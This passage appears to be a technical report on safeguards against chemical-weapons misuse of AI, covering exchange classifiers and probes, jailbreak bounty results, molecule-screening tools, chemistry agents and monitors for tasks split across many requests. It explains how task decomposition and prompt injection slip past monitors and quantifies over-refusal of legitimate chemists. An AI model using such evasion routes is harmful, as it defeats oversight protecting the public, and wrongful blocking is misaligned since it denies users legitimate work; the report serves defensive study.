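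The paper also includes a simple model of how much imperfect protection helps. Suppose a project has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and an unguarded model's help gives a 95% chance of success at each. The chance of finishing is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. With a screen, suppose the person gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed answer, which gives a 50% chance of success, the other 40%. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of finishing falls to about 2 in a million. As acknowledged in the paper, the model assumes that steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a bad answer by asking again, so the finding that screening lowers the chance of finishing is more credible than the size of the drop.

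### The 2026 successor

An answer can look harmless to a classifier that can't see the request, yet may be plainly harmful as a reply to that request. To address this, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two separate screens with one exchange classifier. It scores the request first, then keeps scoring the answer together with everything before it in the conversation.

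The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the old pair because a larger model now had to process the answers. The researchers reduced this by adding a lighter first stage that checks every exchange and passes doubtful ones to the stronger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computing time and the user never notices it, so the developer can set that stage's threshold low and use a weaker model for it.

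In the final version, the stage that uses less computation is a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a score. The model already computes the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

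Training a probe to judge unfinished answers takes some care. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange can open in the same way as a harmless one. Standard training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, which leaves it free to score the opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word could not stop an answer. When the probe's score passes its threshold, the stronger classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines them:

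final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers compared four designs. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it drew answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious breaches | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
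| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the best-supported result. If the 2025 design adds roughly 24% to the cost of running a model, as in the earlier tests, the probe design adds less than 1%. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would have found about four serious breaches in 198,000 attempts, and they found one. If attempts were independent, a design no more robust than the 2025 one would do this well by chance about one time in nine. The designs also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and bounties between rounds. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using substantial effort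 and automated tools. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak.

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran their system silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic and recorded what it would have refused. The refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with an earlier 2025 figure of 0.38%. The new architecture accounts for only a small part of that drop, since their rebuild of the old design refused 0.073%.

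The rules and test questions covered chemistry, but the paper pools the chemistry results with those for other weapons and gives no false-positive rate for chemists. That omission may matter to them because, according to the paper, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The second stage may correct many of those flags, but a chemist can't tell from the average whether it does.

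### Ten million exchanges

The rarity of harmful requests matters even more at the scale of a large service. In an invented example, a developer handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. A classifier with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 99 of the harmful exchanges but also flags about 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags is correct.

The developer now sends the flagged exchanges to a second stage with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If its errors are independent of the first stage's, it keeps about 94 of the 99 harmful exchanges and about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms, so nearly half of the remaining flags are correct. Overall recall drops from 99% to 94% because the second stage misses some of the harmful exchanges it receives and cannot recover those the first stage missed.

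The second stage makes human review possible. At five minutes a flag, reviewers would need about 840 hours to read the flags from the first stage alone, but only about 16 hours with both stages. If only one flag in a hundred is a real case, reviewers may also start dismissing flags by habit and miss the real one.

Independence is a generous assumption, though. The legitimate exchanges that the first stage wrongly flags are those that look most like weapons work, such as a pesticide chemist's questions about toxicity, so the second stage will probably wrongly flag them more often than other legitimate exchanges. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the first stage's false alarms, 3,000 would remain and only about 3% of flags would be correct.

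Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, probably because the probe uses the model's internal activations. This difference helps with attacks that one stage alone would miss, but the data contained only attacks, so the finding is little help in estimating false alarms. On real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage and the system refused 0.05% of all exchanges, so the second stage cleared roughly 99 of every 100 it received. Many of those were probably easy to clear, since the probe's threshold was so low.

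False alarms also cluster in certain subjects, which an overall false-positive rate doesn't show. Suppose the first stage's overall rate is 0.1%, or 10,000 false alarms in the 10 million exchanges, and technical chemistry accounts for 200,000 of the exchanges and 6,000 of the false alarms. A technical chemistry question then has a 3% chance of triggering a false alarm, compared with 0.04% for any other question. If the developer blocks on the first flag, a chemist who asks 50 such questions a week has about a 78% chance of at least one wrongful block that week, assuming each question carries the same independent risk.

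False alarms are a bigger problem in long automated tasks, because a single one can interrupt hours of work. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that safety classifiers triggered on 5% of one coding benchmark with that model, down from 42%. Those classifiers screen for cyber misuse, but a chemist who gives an agent a long research task risks the same kind of interruption.

### What developers disclose about their filters

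To repeat this calculation for a real product, an outsider would need each stage's recall and false-positive rate, with separate figures for chemists. Anthropic's two papers come closest to providing these, but they cover research versions and older models. Its 2026 system cards mostly describe which protections apply. The Opus 5 card describes training-data filtering only in general terms, as deduplication and classification. Anthropic judges that, with its safeguards in place, the catastrophic risk from Opus 5's help with known chemical and biological weapons is low but "still not negligible".

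*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar stack for the GPT-6 Astra model: trained refusals, classifiers around the model, classifiers that use its activations, later offline detection, and context from other conversations. That account concerns cyber misuse, so it can't show that the same layers cover chemistry. For biology, Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system whose first stage checks only whether an exchange concerns biology and sends those that do to a more expensive second stage. A chemical version would send every homework question about acids to the second stage. That would be harmless if the second stage were accurate, but it would save less money than using a probe for signs of misuse as the first stage.

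In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (2026), OpenAI reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, including in severe cases where the danger comes from the context and not from an explicit request. These results reflect the model's refusal training, so they don't show how often a filter makes errors.

Google DeepMind and xAI had disclosed much less when Stein-Perlman compared the companies in August 2025. Google DeepMind did not specify whether its classifiers blocked harmful answers, and xAI did not explain what its filters were. xAI also claimed that even without the filters, its model answered none of the harmful requests in its tests by default and 1% under a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman found this claim dubious. His comparison is more than a year old and may no longer describe either company. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)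 covers a newer model. Its developer removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training text, then trained a separate safety model and merged what it had learned into Beam. The developer plans to add data filters aimed at individual harms later.

A developer may have good filters that it doesn't describe, and some secrecy is sensible. Sharma and colleagues left details out of their paper to protect the system. But developers could publish a filter's false-positive rate on ordinary chemistry questions without revealing how the filter works. That figure would help an attacker very little, and chemists need it to judge whether they can rely on a product.

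### Harm that no single exchange shows

All these measurements concern exchanges that are harmful in themselves. Suppose instead that a project needs A, B and C, and one person asks about each in a separate conversation. Thousands of students and chemists ask the same questions, so the correct label for each exchange, taken alone, is "allowed", and a perfect classifier would pass all three. Lowering its threshold enough to catch them would also block everyone else who asks those questions.

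An exchange classifier can use earlier turns of the same conversation, but nothing from a conversation the week before. A slower second check doesn't help, because it receives only what the first stage flags, and here the first stage flags nothing. To connect the three requests, a developer needs a stateful monitor, which keeps evidence from earlier requests and uses it to judge new ones.

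## Screening molecules and synthesis plans

Some of the evidence that a stateful monitor could connect isn't written in sentences. When a chemist submits only a molecule to a retrosynthesis tool or a toxicity predictor, a classifier trained on conversations has little text to analyze. Chemistry software therefore needs to screen the molecules themselves.

A list of names is not enough to check whether a molecule falls under the treaty's schedules. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals* points out that the schedules list classes of chemicals rather than every relevant chemical. A class has a fixed core with positions where different groups of atoms may attach. If an entry had three such positions and allowed 20 groups at each (invented figures), it would cover 8,000 chemicals, many of which might never have been made or named.

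### The steps of a structure screen

The software first converts whatever the user typed into a chemical structure, then redraws it by fixed rules so that equivalent inputs come out the same. This is necessary because one chemical can have a dozen names, several registry numbers and many correct drawings, and slightly different forms of it may have their own registry numbers. When the conversion fails, the screen should report "unknown" and pass the case to a person rather than treat the input as cleared.

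Next, the software compares the standard structure with the individual chemicals and families on the control lists. If nothing matches, it can estimate the hazard. It makes sense to look for existing measurements first, since a prediction is needed only where nobody has tested the chemical. *Applications of the InChI in cheminformatics with the CDK and Bioclipse* describes exact lookup as the first step in assessing the safety of a new structure, and gives the example of a withdrawn medicine matched to earlier positive results in two databases.

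Uncertain cases go to an expert, who needs to see why the software flagged them. Chemaxon's *Compliance Checker User's Guide* describes a commercial product whose results table has a row for each law that a compound matches. Each row gives example substances and a link to the structural rule behind the match. A chemist can use the rule to decide quickly whether the software applied it correctly, which would not be possible with only a score such as 0.8.

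A person who submits a molecule to a public design tool should probably see only the screening decision and a way to appeal it. The OPCW working group warned that openly accessible property predictors could help people search for harmful compounds, and a screen that returned its own toxicity estimate would add to that risk.

### Software that checks control lists

Stefano Costanzi, a chemist at American University in Washington, has done much of the published work on matching chemicals to control lists. Much of that work was for customs officers, who may have seconds to decide whether a substance on an export form is controlled. *Lists of Chemical Warfare Agents and Precursors from International Nonproliferation Frameworks* (Costanzi, Slavick and colleagues, 2020) adds chemical structures to the entries in the treaty's schedules and in the lists of two groups of exporting countries, the Australia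 Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Costanzi Research Group publishes the annotated lists as web tables. Someone has to maintain a reference database of this kind. Costanzi, Slavick and colleagues (2023), for example, later issued a correction to the paper.

The group then built a prototype with the Stimson Center, a policy institute. The prototype's database covers eight control lists, including sanctions lists for Syria and Russia, according to the Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023). It stores each family of chemicals as a general pattern, whereas the OPCW's database of scheduled chemicals lists known members one by one. The pattern can therefore match a family member that nobody had made when the database was written.

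The Stimson Center tested the prototype in three rounds in 2022 and found that "under the right circumstances" it could quickly turn a name or registry number into a structure and match it to the lists. The center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing* describes how a Canadian response team also tried it on a laptop in a simulated chemical emergency, during an exercise with Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The testers found that the prototype was not ready for front-line officers. It couldn't pick out the chemical from the other text on an export form or process many queries at once, and users sometimes had to consult outside databases before a search would work.

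Costanzi has since released a free web application, Chemical Match Finder for Chemical Weapons Control Lists (CMF-CW). American University describes it as original software with its own engine for interpreting structures, whereas the prototype ran on a commercial program. Given a chemical's name or other identifier, it checks the treaty's schedules, the Australia Group's list of precursors, the Wassenaar list of toxic agents and other lists.

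Neither the university's announcement nor the Stimson Center's accounts give an error rate. The tests show that the approach works and that officers had trouble with the prototype, but a software vendor couldn't use them to estimate how often the software would be wrong. An error rate would also have to include inputs the software could not convert. Suppose a test set has 1,000 entries, 12 of them controlled chemicals. The software converts 950 entries and finds all 10 of the controlled chemicals among them, but the other two are among the 50 it can't convert. Its recall is 100% on the entries it converted but 83% on the whole set, which is the figure that matters at a border.

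### What each method catches and wrongly flags

A molecule either matches a list or does not, but similarity and toxicity scores are estimates, so a developer has to choose how high a score should trigger a review.

A similarity score measures how much two structures have in common. A common method records which small structural features each molecule has, then divides the number of features they share by the number found in at least one of them. If molecule A has 40 features, B has 50 and they share 30, then 60 features appear in at least one of them and the similarity is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5. The calculation is quick and works for any molecule, but it usually gives every feature the same weight, even though toxicity can depend on one small part of a molecule. Two molecules with a high score may therefore have very different effects.

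| Method | What it catches | What it wrongly flags | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Chemicals that a list names individually | Lawful work with those chemicals | The list entry |
| Family matching | Members of a listed family, including new ones | Lawful work, and members that pose little danger | The entry and the rule that matched |
| Similarity score | Unlisted chemicals that look like listed ones | Harmless chemicals that share a common core | The closest listed chemical, though not why the likeness matters |
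| Toxicity prediction | Unlisted chemicals that resemble known poisons in ways the model has learned | Toxic chemicals with ordinary uses, and harmless ones that the model misjudges | Often only the score, unless the tool shows the data behind it |

Exact and family matches are reliable enough to stop a program automatically, at least until someone has checked who the user is. Similarity and toxicity scores are better for deciding what an expert reviews next. A vendor that blocked users based on these scores would often block legitimate ones and could give them little explanation, because the software doesn't produce one.

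### Prediction error, medicines and pesticides

The toxicity models that the OPCW group cited averaged 87% balanced accuracy. Suppose a model correctly classifies 87% of dangerous molecules and 87% of harmless ones, and a drug company runs 10,000 molecules through it, 20 of them dangerous. The model flags about 17 of the 20 dangerous molecules and about 1,297 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Only about 1 flag in 77 is correct, mainly because dangerous molecules are so rare, as real misuse is among the requests that chat classifiers screen.

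Part of the error in hazard predictions comes from the training data, which is sometimes wrong because repeated animal tests of the same chemical do not always agree. Predictions are also less reliable for molecules unlike those in the training data. Some software measures this difference and marks such predictions as unreliable, and a screen should send those molecules for review rather than treat them as low-scoring. Error matters most near the cutoff. If a model scored hazard from 0 to 100 with a typical error of 15 points (invented figures), a cutoff of 70 would separate a 20 from a 95 quite safely, but a molecule that scored 62 could belong on either side.

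When a company searching for new drugs steers a molecule generator towards low predicted toxicity, the generator will tend to produce molecules whose toxicity the predictor underestimates. The company would do better to check the results with a second model, built on different data, than to rerun the first.

Medicines and pesticides cause many of the false alarms. Some Alzheimer's medicines and many insecticides block the same enzyme as nerve agents, and some cancer drugs came out of research on mustard gas. A similarity tool detects the shared chemistry and a toxicity model detects the shared effect on the body, so both may flag the same molecule without any evidence of a weapon, and neither accounts for dose.

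A vendor can keep a list of approved medicines and registered pesticides and clear them automatically. This avoids many unnecessary reviews, but it doesn't help the companies that rely most on design software, because their compounds are too new to be on the list. The vendor has to know these customers or have a chemist available who can answer them the same day.

### Synthesis plans and chemistry agents

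A synthesis plan includes the structures of the target, the starting materials and the intermediates. A retrosynthesis tool should screen the target before searching for a route, and screen the whole route before showing the user anything. Checking more structures produces more false alarms. If a screen wrongly flags 1% of harmless structures, a harmless plan with 12 structures has about an 11% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming the errors are independent. Matches on starting materials should count for less than matches on the target, because industry uses some scheduled precursors in large quantities.

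*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* describes ChemCrow, a 2024 agent that checks a molecule against the treaty's schedules and the Australia Group's precursor list whenever a user asks how to make it or asks the agent to make it. If the molecule is listed, the agent stops. If it isn't, the agent calculates its similarity to the listed chemicals and gives a warning when the score is high. Because the check runs automatically, it is a stronger safeguard than a lookup that the language model might not run. *SynAsk* describes a synthesis assistant with a tool for checking a molecule's regulatory status, grouped with tools for finding its weight and registry number. This helps chemists who want to obey the law, but telling users a molecule's status doesn't stop them from making it.

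Later papers describe more kinds of control, though these are often only advice. *Large Language Models to Accelerate Organic Chemistry Synthesis* (2025) presents Chemma, a model its developers offer online. They restricted the service to fixed prompt templates and urged users to have experienced chemists review its procedures before any lab work. They planned to add automated screening of chemical properties but had not yet done so.

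*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues for separating what a model can do from what it has permission to do. The model may propose any action, but other software decides whether to carry it out, using identity checks, limits on the chemicals in stock, a list of allowed actions and approval in stages. That software also keeps a log, and people can stop the equipment without going through the model. The review warns against relying on one generative model to approve another's work. Two language models may miss the same problem, whereas a check against a list gives the same answer however persuasive the request is.

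*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends similar safeguards before high-risk actions, including human approval and checks for controlled chemicals. One system it covers, AutoLabs, writes procedures that laboratory equipment can run and has a person verify them before they run. But the survey still uses ChemCrow as its example of safety-aware tool use, which suggests that published agents' safety checks have not advanced far beyond ChemCrow's.

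Developers have also published little about how much these checks hinder legitimate users. *The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs* (2025) argues that earlier work on chemistry models either neglected safety or, in ChemCrow's case, barely covered the trade-off between safety and usefulness. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) measures both whether language models help with harmless molecules and whether they refuse controlled ones. Its main set has 50 harmless molecules and 232 from five controlled categories: poisons, explosives, controlled drugs, substances banned in sport and chemical warfare agents. The benchmark gives models only the structures, so they can't refuse just because a name is alarming.

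The benchmark averages the refusal rates of the five controlled categories, equally weighted. A model that refused everything in four categories and nothing in the fifth would score 80%, even if the fifth was chemical warfare agents. Anyone using the benchmark to judge a chemical weapons safeguard therefore needs the separate figure for that category. The harmless set has only 50 requests, so a model that refused none of them could still wrongly refuse nearly 6% of harmless requests in general. The rate for pesticide chemists could be higher if few of the 50 resemble their work.

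### What the OPCW group proposed for vendors

A vendor can build all of these checks and still not know who is using its tools. The OPCW group found that some companies offer synthesis and retrosynthesis tools with limited or no verification of users. It was also concerned about "black-box" services, where a customer submits a structure or a goal and gets an answer without seeing the model or data behind it. The group wrote that such services could enable misuse if they lack user checks or clear limits on use.

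The group identified three measures vendors could take. They could verify a user's identity, and where appropriate their employer and purpose, before giving access to advanced functions. They could use filters to block attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals. They could also test a model before release for capabilities that would seriously help with a weapon. The group took these ideas largely from work on biological tools and laboratory services, and said only that similar approaches "may be relevant" to chemistry. It offered no evidence of how well these measures work on a retrosynthesis tool.

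The group asks less of the companies in its formal recommendations. It wants the OPCW to keep a list of vendors, with special attention to tools that the public can use without verification. The list would record which companies already have user checks or filters and where the gaps are, without endorsing any of them, and would help the OPCW's staff decide which vendors to approach. The group also wants partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific publishers, and suggests that the OPCW could contribute to certification standards for AI in chemistry.

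This is a modest programme, but it suits an organisation that cannot give orders to a software company. A small vendor may never have considered the treaty, and a conversation could be enough to persuade it to add a list check, particularly now that free software for this exists. Outreach will do little to persuade a vendor that sees verification as a cost its competitors don't bear. Certification might persuade such a vendor if large customers, such as drug companies, refused to buy uncertified tools.

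### Software that runs on the user's own machine

These measures all work less well once the software leaves the vendor's servers. Users who download an open-source program can remove its filter, so the filter can't be the only protection against someone determined to misuse the program. It is still worth including, because most people keep the default settings and a warning can prevent an honest mistake.

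When a company installs the software on its own premises, the vendor sees no queries. Drug developers often insist on this arrangement because their unpublished structures are among their most valuable secrets. The vendor can still build the list check into the product and leave the company to review the flags, since the company has compliance staff, legal duties and a reason to keep logs.

For open releases, the most important decision comes before publication. A developer can test the model, keep the most worrying functions on a hosted service, or leave hazardous data out of the training set, as some language model developers do. Leaving data out is harder for a toxicity predictor, which has to be trained on toxic chemicals to recognise them. If the developer removes the most dangerous examples, the model may become least reliable on the compounds that a safety team most needs to catch.

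## Recognising a harmful task spread over many requests

Software that screens chemical structures checks one molecule or plan at a time, just as an exchange classifier checks one exchange at a time. Neither can detect a prohibited project if each of its parts is acceptable on its own.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally defines decomposition as the use of a set of requests that together accomplish a harmful goal, although no single request does so. For a monitor, the probability of the harmful goal is close to zero given only the latest message, but it may approach one given the earlier messages as well.

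*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) and *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) found that splitting a task can reduce refusals. Both also propose defences that retain evidence from a user's earlier requests.

### How much one request reveals

Brown and colleagues first measured what a classifier can learn from each part on its own. They took two sets of technical questions on the same topics, one that leading models almost never refuse and one that those models consistently refuse. They had a model split the questions into smaller requests, then had the classifier identify which set each request came from.

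They report the results as AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. For example, if three harmful requests score 9, 6 and 4, and three harmless ones score 7, 3 and 2, the harmful request scores higher in seven of the nine harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.78.

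Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, reached an AUC of 0.60 on the divided requests, compared with 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After Brown and colleagues trained it on a fifth of the material, the figures rose to 0.76 and 0.89. An AUC of 0.76 is too low to justify blocking anyone over one request, but it shows that requests from a harmful project look slightly different on average from harmless ones, and this weak evidence can accumulate over many requests.

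Suppose a classifier marks 40% of the requests in harmful projects as mildly suspicious and 10% of ordinary requests (invented figures). One mark multiplies the odds that a project is harmful by four. Four marks in ten requests multiply the odds by about 22, after accounting for the six unmarked requests, which lower them. This calculation assumes that the requests are independent, but a pesticide chemist's requests are related. The same feature of the work may cause every mark, in which case the marks after the first add almost no evidence.

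The defences differ in what they keep and what they examine.

| Design | What the monitor examines | What it keeps | What leads to a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation monitor | Every message so far | The current conversation | The requests together suggest a harmful goal |
| Action-focused monitor | The agent's latest step, with or without the earlier messages | The current conversation, or nothing | The step looks harmful |
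| Suspicious-request buffer | A new request and the user's most suspicious earlier ones | Up to 30 past requests | The collection suggests misuse |
| Capability record | The system's answers | A yes-or-no mark for each component | The user has obtained enough components |

### Monitoring one conversation

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, at the University of Oxford, compared the first two designs in a benchmark published in October 2026. They started from 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones that other researchers had written as lists of requests. The harmful lists have between three and thirteen requests, with a median of seven. A language model then wrote the turns of an agent carrying out the requests and made up the results of the agent's tool calls. The transcripts average about 30 messages.

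The monitors are language models that rate messages for suspicion from 1 to 10 and raise a flag once a rating reaches a threshold. Pramod and colleagues set the thresholds so that each monitor flagged at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. Within that limit, a monitor that rated all the requests in a conversation together caught 96% of the split tasks.

A much simpler monitor, which saw only the agent's latest message, caught 78%, so in most of these transcripts at least one of the agent's steps looked suspicious on its own. Many of the tasks involve email, accounts and files, where a single step, such as logging in with someone else's password, can be visibly wrong. This benchmark is probably easier than the chemical case, because someone who asks a chat model about five pieces of chemistry may get five answers that each look ordinary.

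The 10% limit is also generous, since misuse is so rare that nearly every flag in a real service would be false.

### Whether the flag comes at a useful time

Pramod and colleagues also checked whether a monitor's first flag fell between the agent's first commitment to a harmful step and the step that completes the goal. A flag raised after the task is finished comes too late, and one raised at the opening message gives a reviewer nothing to act on. If an agent first commits to something harmful at message 18 and completes the task at message 27 (invented figures), a first flag anywhere from 18 to 27 counts as on time. In the benchmark's split tasks, the median interval was 10 messages long.

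| Monitor | Split tasks caught | First flag in the correct interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, rating the requests together | 96% | 17% |
| Latest message only, rating the agent's action | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation, rating the agent's action | 94% | 43% |
| Extracts chosen by a first model and rated by a second | 93% | 50% |

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. The researchers examined a sample of 21 early flags and found that many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, nothing harmful had appeared in the conversation.

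An early flag can be useful, since a developer would rather stop a weapons project during preparation than halfway through. But the reviewer then sees only the preparation, which may look the same as an ordinary user's work. In chemistry, preparation may consist of textbook questions, so a monitor that flags it would also flag many ordinary users who ask the same questions.

The gap between 17% and 43% also overstates the difference between the two designs. The monitor that rates requests can flag a user's message just before the agent's harmful reply, which the scoring rule counts as one message early. When Pramod and colleagues adjusted for this, the two monitors' timing was about equally good. They also set the thresholds for the timing results on the same transcripts they used for scoring. Setting them on separate transcripts lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage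 points on average.

Monitors that rate an agent's actions have a clearer advantage when the harmful instruction does not come from the user. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a document, email or web page that an agent will process. On these attacks, the whole-conversation monitor that rated requests had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, while the version that rated actions reached 0.985. Chemistry agents routinely draw on papers and databases, so their operators need protection against prompt injection as well as split requests.

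### Requests that the model refuses

A monitor may also flag a conversation in which the model was about to refuse. To measure this, Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful transcripts up to a chosen point and had the agent refuse to continue there. In one set, the agent refused at the first harmful step, so it took no harmful action. Action-focused monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies with most of the language models tested. The monitor that rated the requests gave the refusals themselves scores of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 with every model but the smallest.

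Whether it is an error to flag a request the model has already refused depends on the flag's purpose. If the flag is used to stop the conversation, it adds nothing, because the refusal has already protected potential victims, and it takes up a reviewer's time. But if it goes into a record of the user's behaviour, the refused attempt may be some of the best evidence there. It would make sense for developers to log refusals separately from completed answers, so that reviewers can distinguish what a user asked for from what the model provided.

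### The cost of rereading

A monitor that processes the whole conversation at every message handles far more tokens than one that processes each message once. In a hypothetical conversation of 40 messages with 500 tokens each, processing each message once takes 20,000 tokens. Starting again from the beginning at every message takes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 410,000 tokens, about 20 times as many. If every second message is a reply from the agent, checking only after those replies cuts the total to 210,000.

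The computation required grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length, although Pramod and colleagues note that the difference is usually smaller in practice. Developers can also use a small model. Both whole-conversation monitors kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on split tasks even with a 2-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. A service could therefore monitor many conversations this way, though not necessarily with the accuracy that dual-use chemistry requires.

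The benchmark has other weaknesses. One model wrote all the agent's steps in the split tasks, and language models decided where the first harmful step occurred. When a model from another company relabelled 40 of the transcripts, it chose the same message in 27. Of the 1,164 harmful transcripts, which include a second version of each task with unrelated requests mixed in, the raters found no concretely harmful action in 105. Careful readers can therefore disagree about when a split task becomes harmful, or whether any single step is harmful, even when they have the complete transcript.

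### Keeping a user's most suspicious requests

To connect requests from separate conversations, a monitor needs a record attached to the user. The simplest record is a list of the user's most recent requests, but a classifier can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a busy user's older requests soon drop out.

Brown and colleagues instead kept the requests that looked most suspicious, however old they were. Their monitor works in four steps:

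1. A classifier gives every request a score for harmfulness.
2. The system stores up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring requests.
3. When a new request arrives, a second classifier receives the stored requests, ordered from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or benign.
4. If the label is "harmful", the system refuses the user's later requests.

The design stores little text and needs only one extra call to a model. In tests on simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests, it raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when the second classifier was Llama 3 70B, a large general-purpose model. With the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model was worse at judging single requests but better at judging a collection, which suggests that recognising how the parts fit together depends on general reasoning as well as on training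 with examples of misuse.

These figures may not hold for a chemistry product, because the harmful questions covered biology and cybersecurity, and only 50 biology questions passed the researchers' filters. Llama 3 is now an old model, so a current one might do better. But false positives rose considerably for every classifier when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history. An AUC of 0.86 means that if you repeatedly pick one harmful user and one ordinary user at random, the ordinary user gets the more suspicious score in about 14 out of 100 pairs.

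The buffer is also limited because it chooses what to keep by scoring requests one at a time, which decomposition makes unreliable. If component B looks entirely ordinary, it may never enter the buffer, and the second classifier will have to recognise the project without it.

### Why not just read everything?

Current models can process very long texts, so a developer might try giving a model the user's complete history. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) compared this approach with judging each session separately and with keeping only the 50 most significant messages in memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the final judgement in all three cases.

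In the first set, the session judge caught all 26 attack scenarios, the full-history reader 23 and the limited memory 25. In the second set, which used versions that were harder to recognise from single sessions, the session judge caught 14, the full-history reader 13 and the limited memory 19. The full-history reader missed six scenarios that the session judge caught, even though it had access to the same sessions and more.

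Azarafrooz attributes these failures to dilution, in which a large amount of ordinary activity leads the model to interpret the whole history as routine. Lack of space does not explain them, since the longest history in the first set took up less than 15% of the text the model could process at once. If dilution is the cause, larger models with more room for text won't solve the problem by themselves, and developers will still have to choose what to include in the monitor's input.

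The limited memory raised some false alarms. It flagged none of the 14 straightforward harmless scenarios but 3 of the 14 harmless ones that resembled attacks, and professional chemists' requests would be closer to the second group. The scenarios were also synthetic and concerned office and software agents. Each set contained only 26 attacks, so Azarafrooz describes the results as directional. They are reasonable evidence that reading everything can fail, but there are too few of them to establish that a memory of 50 messages is the best alternative.

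### Recording what a user has obtained

The designs described so far all assess how suspicious something looks. Magnet, which Isak and Dressman proposed in August 2026, instead records which components of a harmful capability a user has obtained.

Experts write a list of components for each kind of attack. After each session, a language model receives the AI system's answers, without the user's requests, and marks every component the answers supplied. The screening tool then combines the marks from all the user's sessions and flags the user once the marked components make up a chosen fraction of any list. A reviewer gets a statement such as "this user has obtained four of the six components of attack T", which is much easier to check than a suspicion score.

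The record deliberately leaves out the user's requests, because a false statement of purpose doesn't change what the answer contains. A refusal adds no mark because the user obtained nothing. The drawback is that the record contains no evidence about purpose, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon depends on purpose.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two detectors on 336 scenarios, using the same language model throughout. One detector judged each session separately, and the other kept a user's 20 most suspicious messages. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and F1 combines precision and recall into one number.

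| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% (calculated from the other two) | 75.0% | 84.0% |

The paper describes the test set as balanced, and the percentages fit an even split of 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios. On that basis, the separate-session detector caught 75 of the harmful scenarios, the 20-message detector 121 and Magnet 126. Keeping any history therefore made a large difference, but Magnet caught only five more scenarios than the 20-message detector. Magnet's lead was larger in a further test with heavily padded histories, where its recall stayed between 62% and 73% while the 20-message detector's fell as low as 43%.

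Magnet's precision was about 95% in a test where half the scenarios were harmful, and it would be lower in a service where harmful requests are rarer. Magnet appears to have flagged 6 of the 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6%, which is a high rate for a large service. Many of the harmless scenarios were everyday conversations from a public collection, so the test provides little evidence of how often Magnet would flag users who do technical work close to the components on a list.

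Magnet can detect only attacks that an expert has broken down in advance. Isak and Dressman compare it to antivirus software that matches known signatures, which is precise for familiar threats but of little use against new ones. They weighted every component equally and set the threshold for a successful attack at 50%, and they describe both choices as conventions. They also assumed that each person uses one account. Detecting activity spread across accounts needs another kind of monitor, such as the one in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026).

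### A capability record worked through

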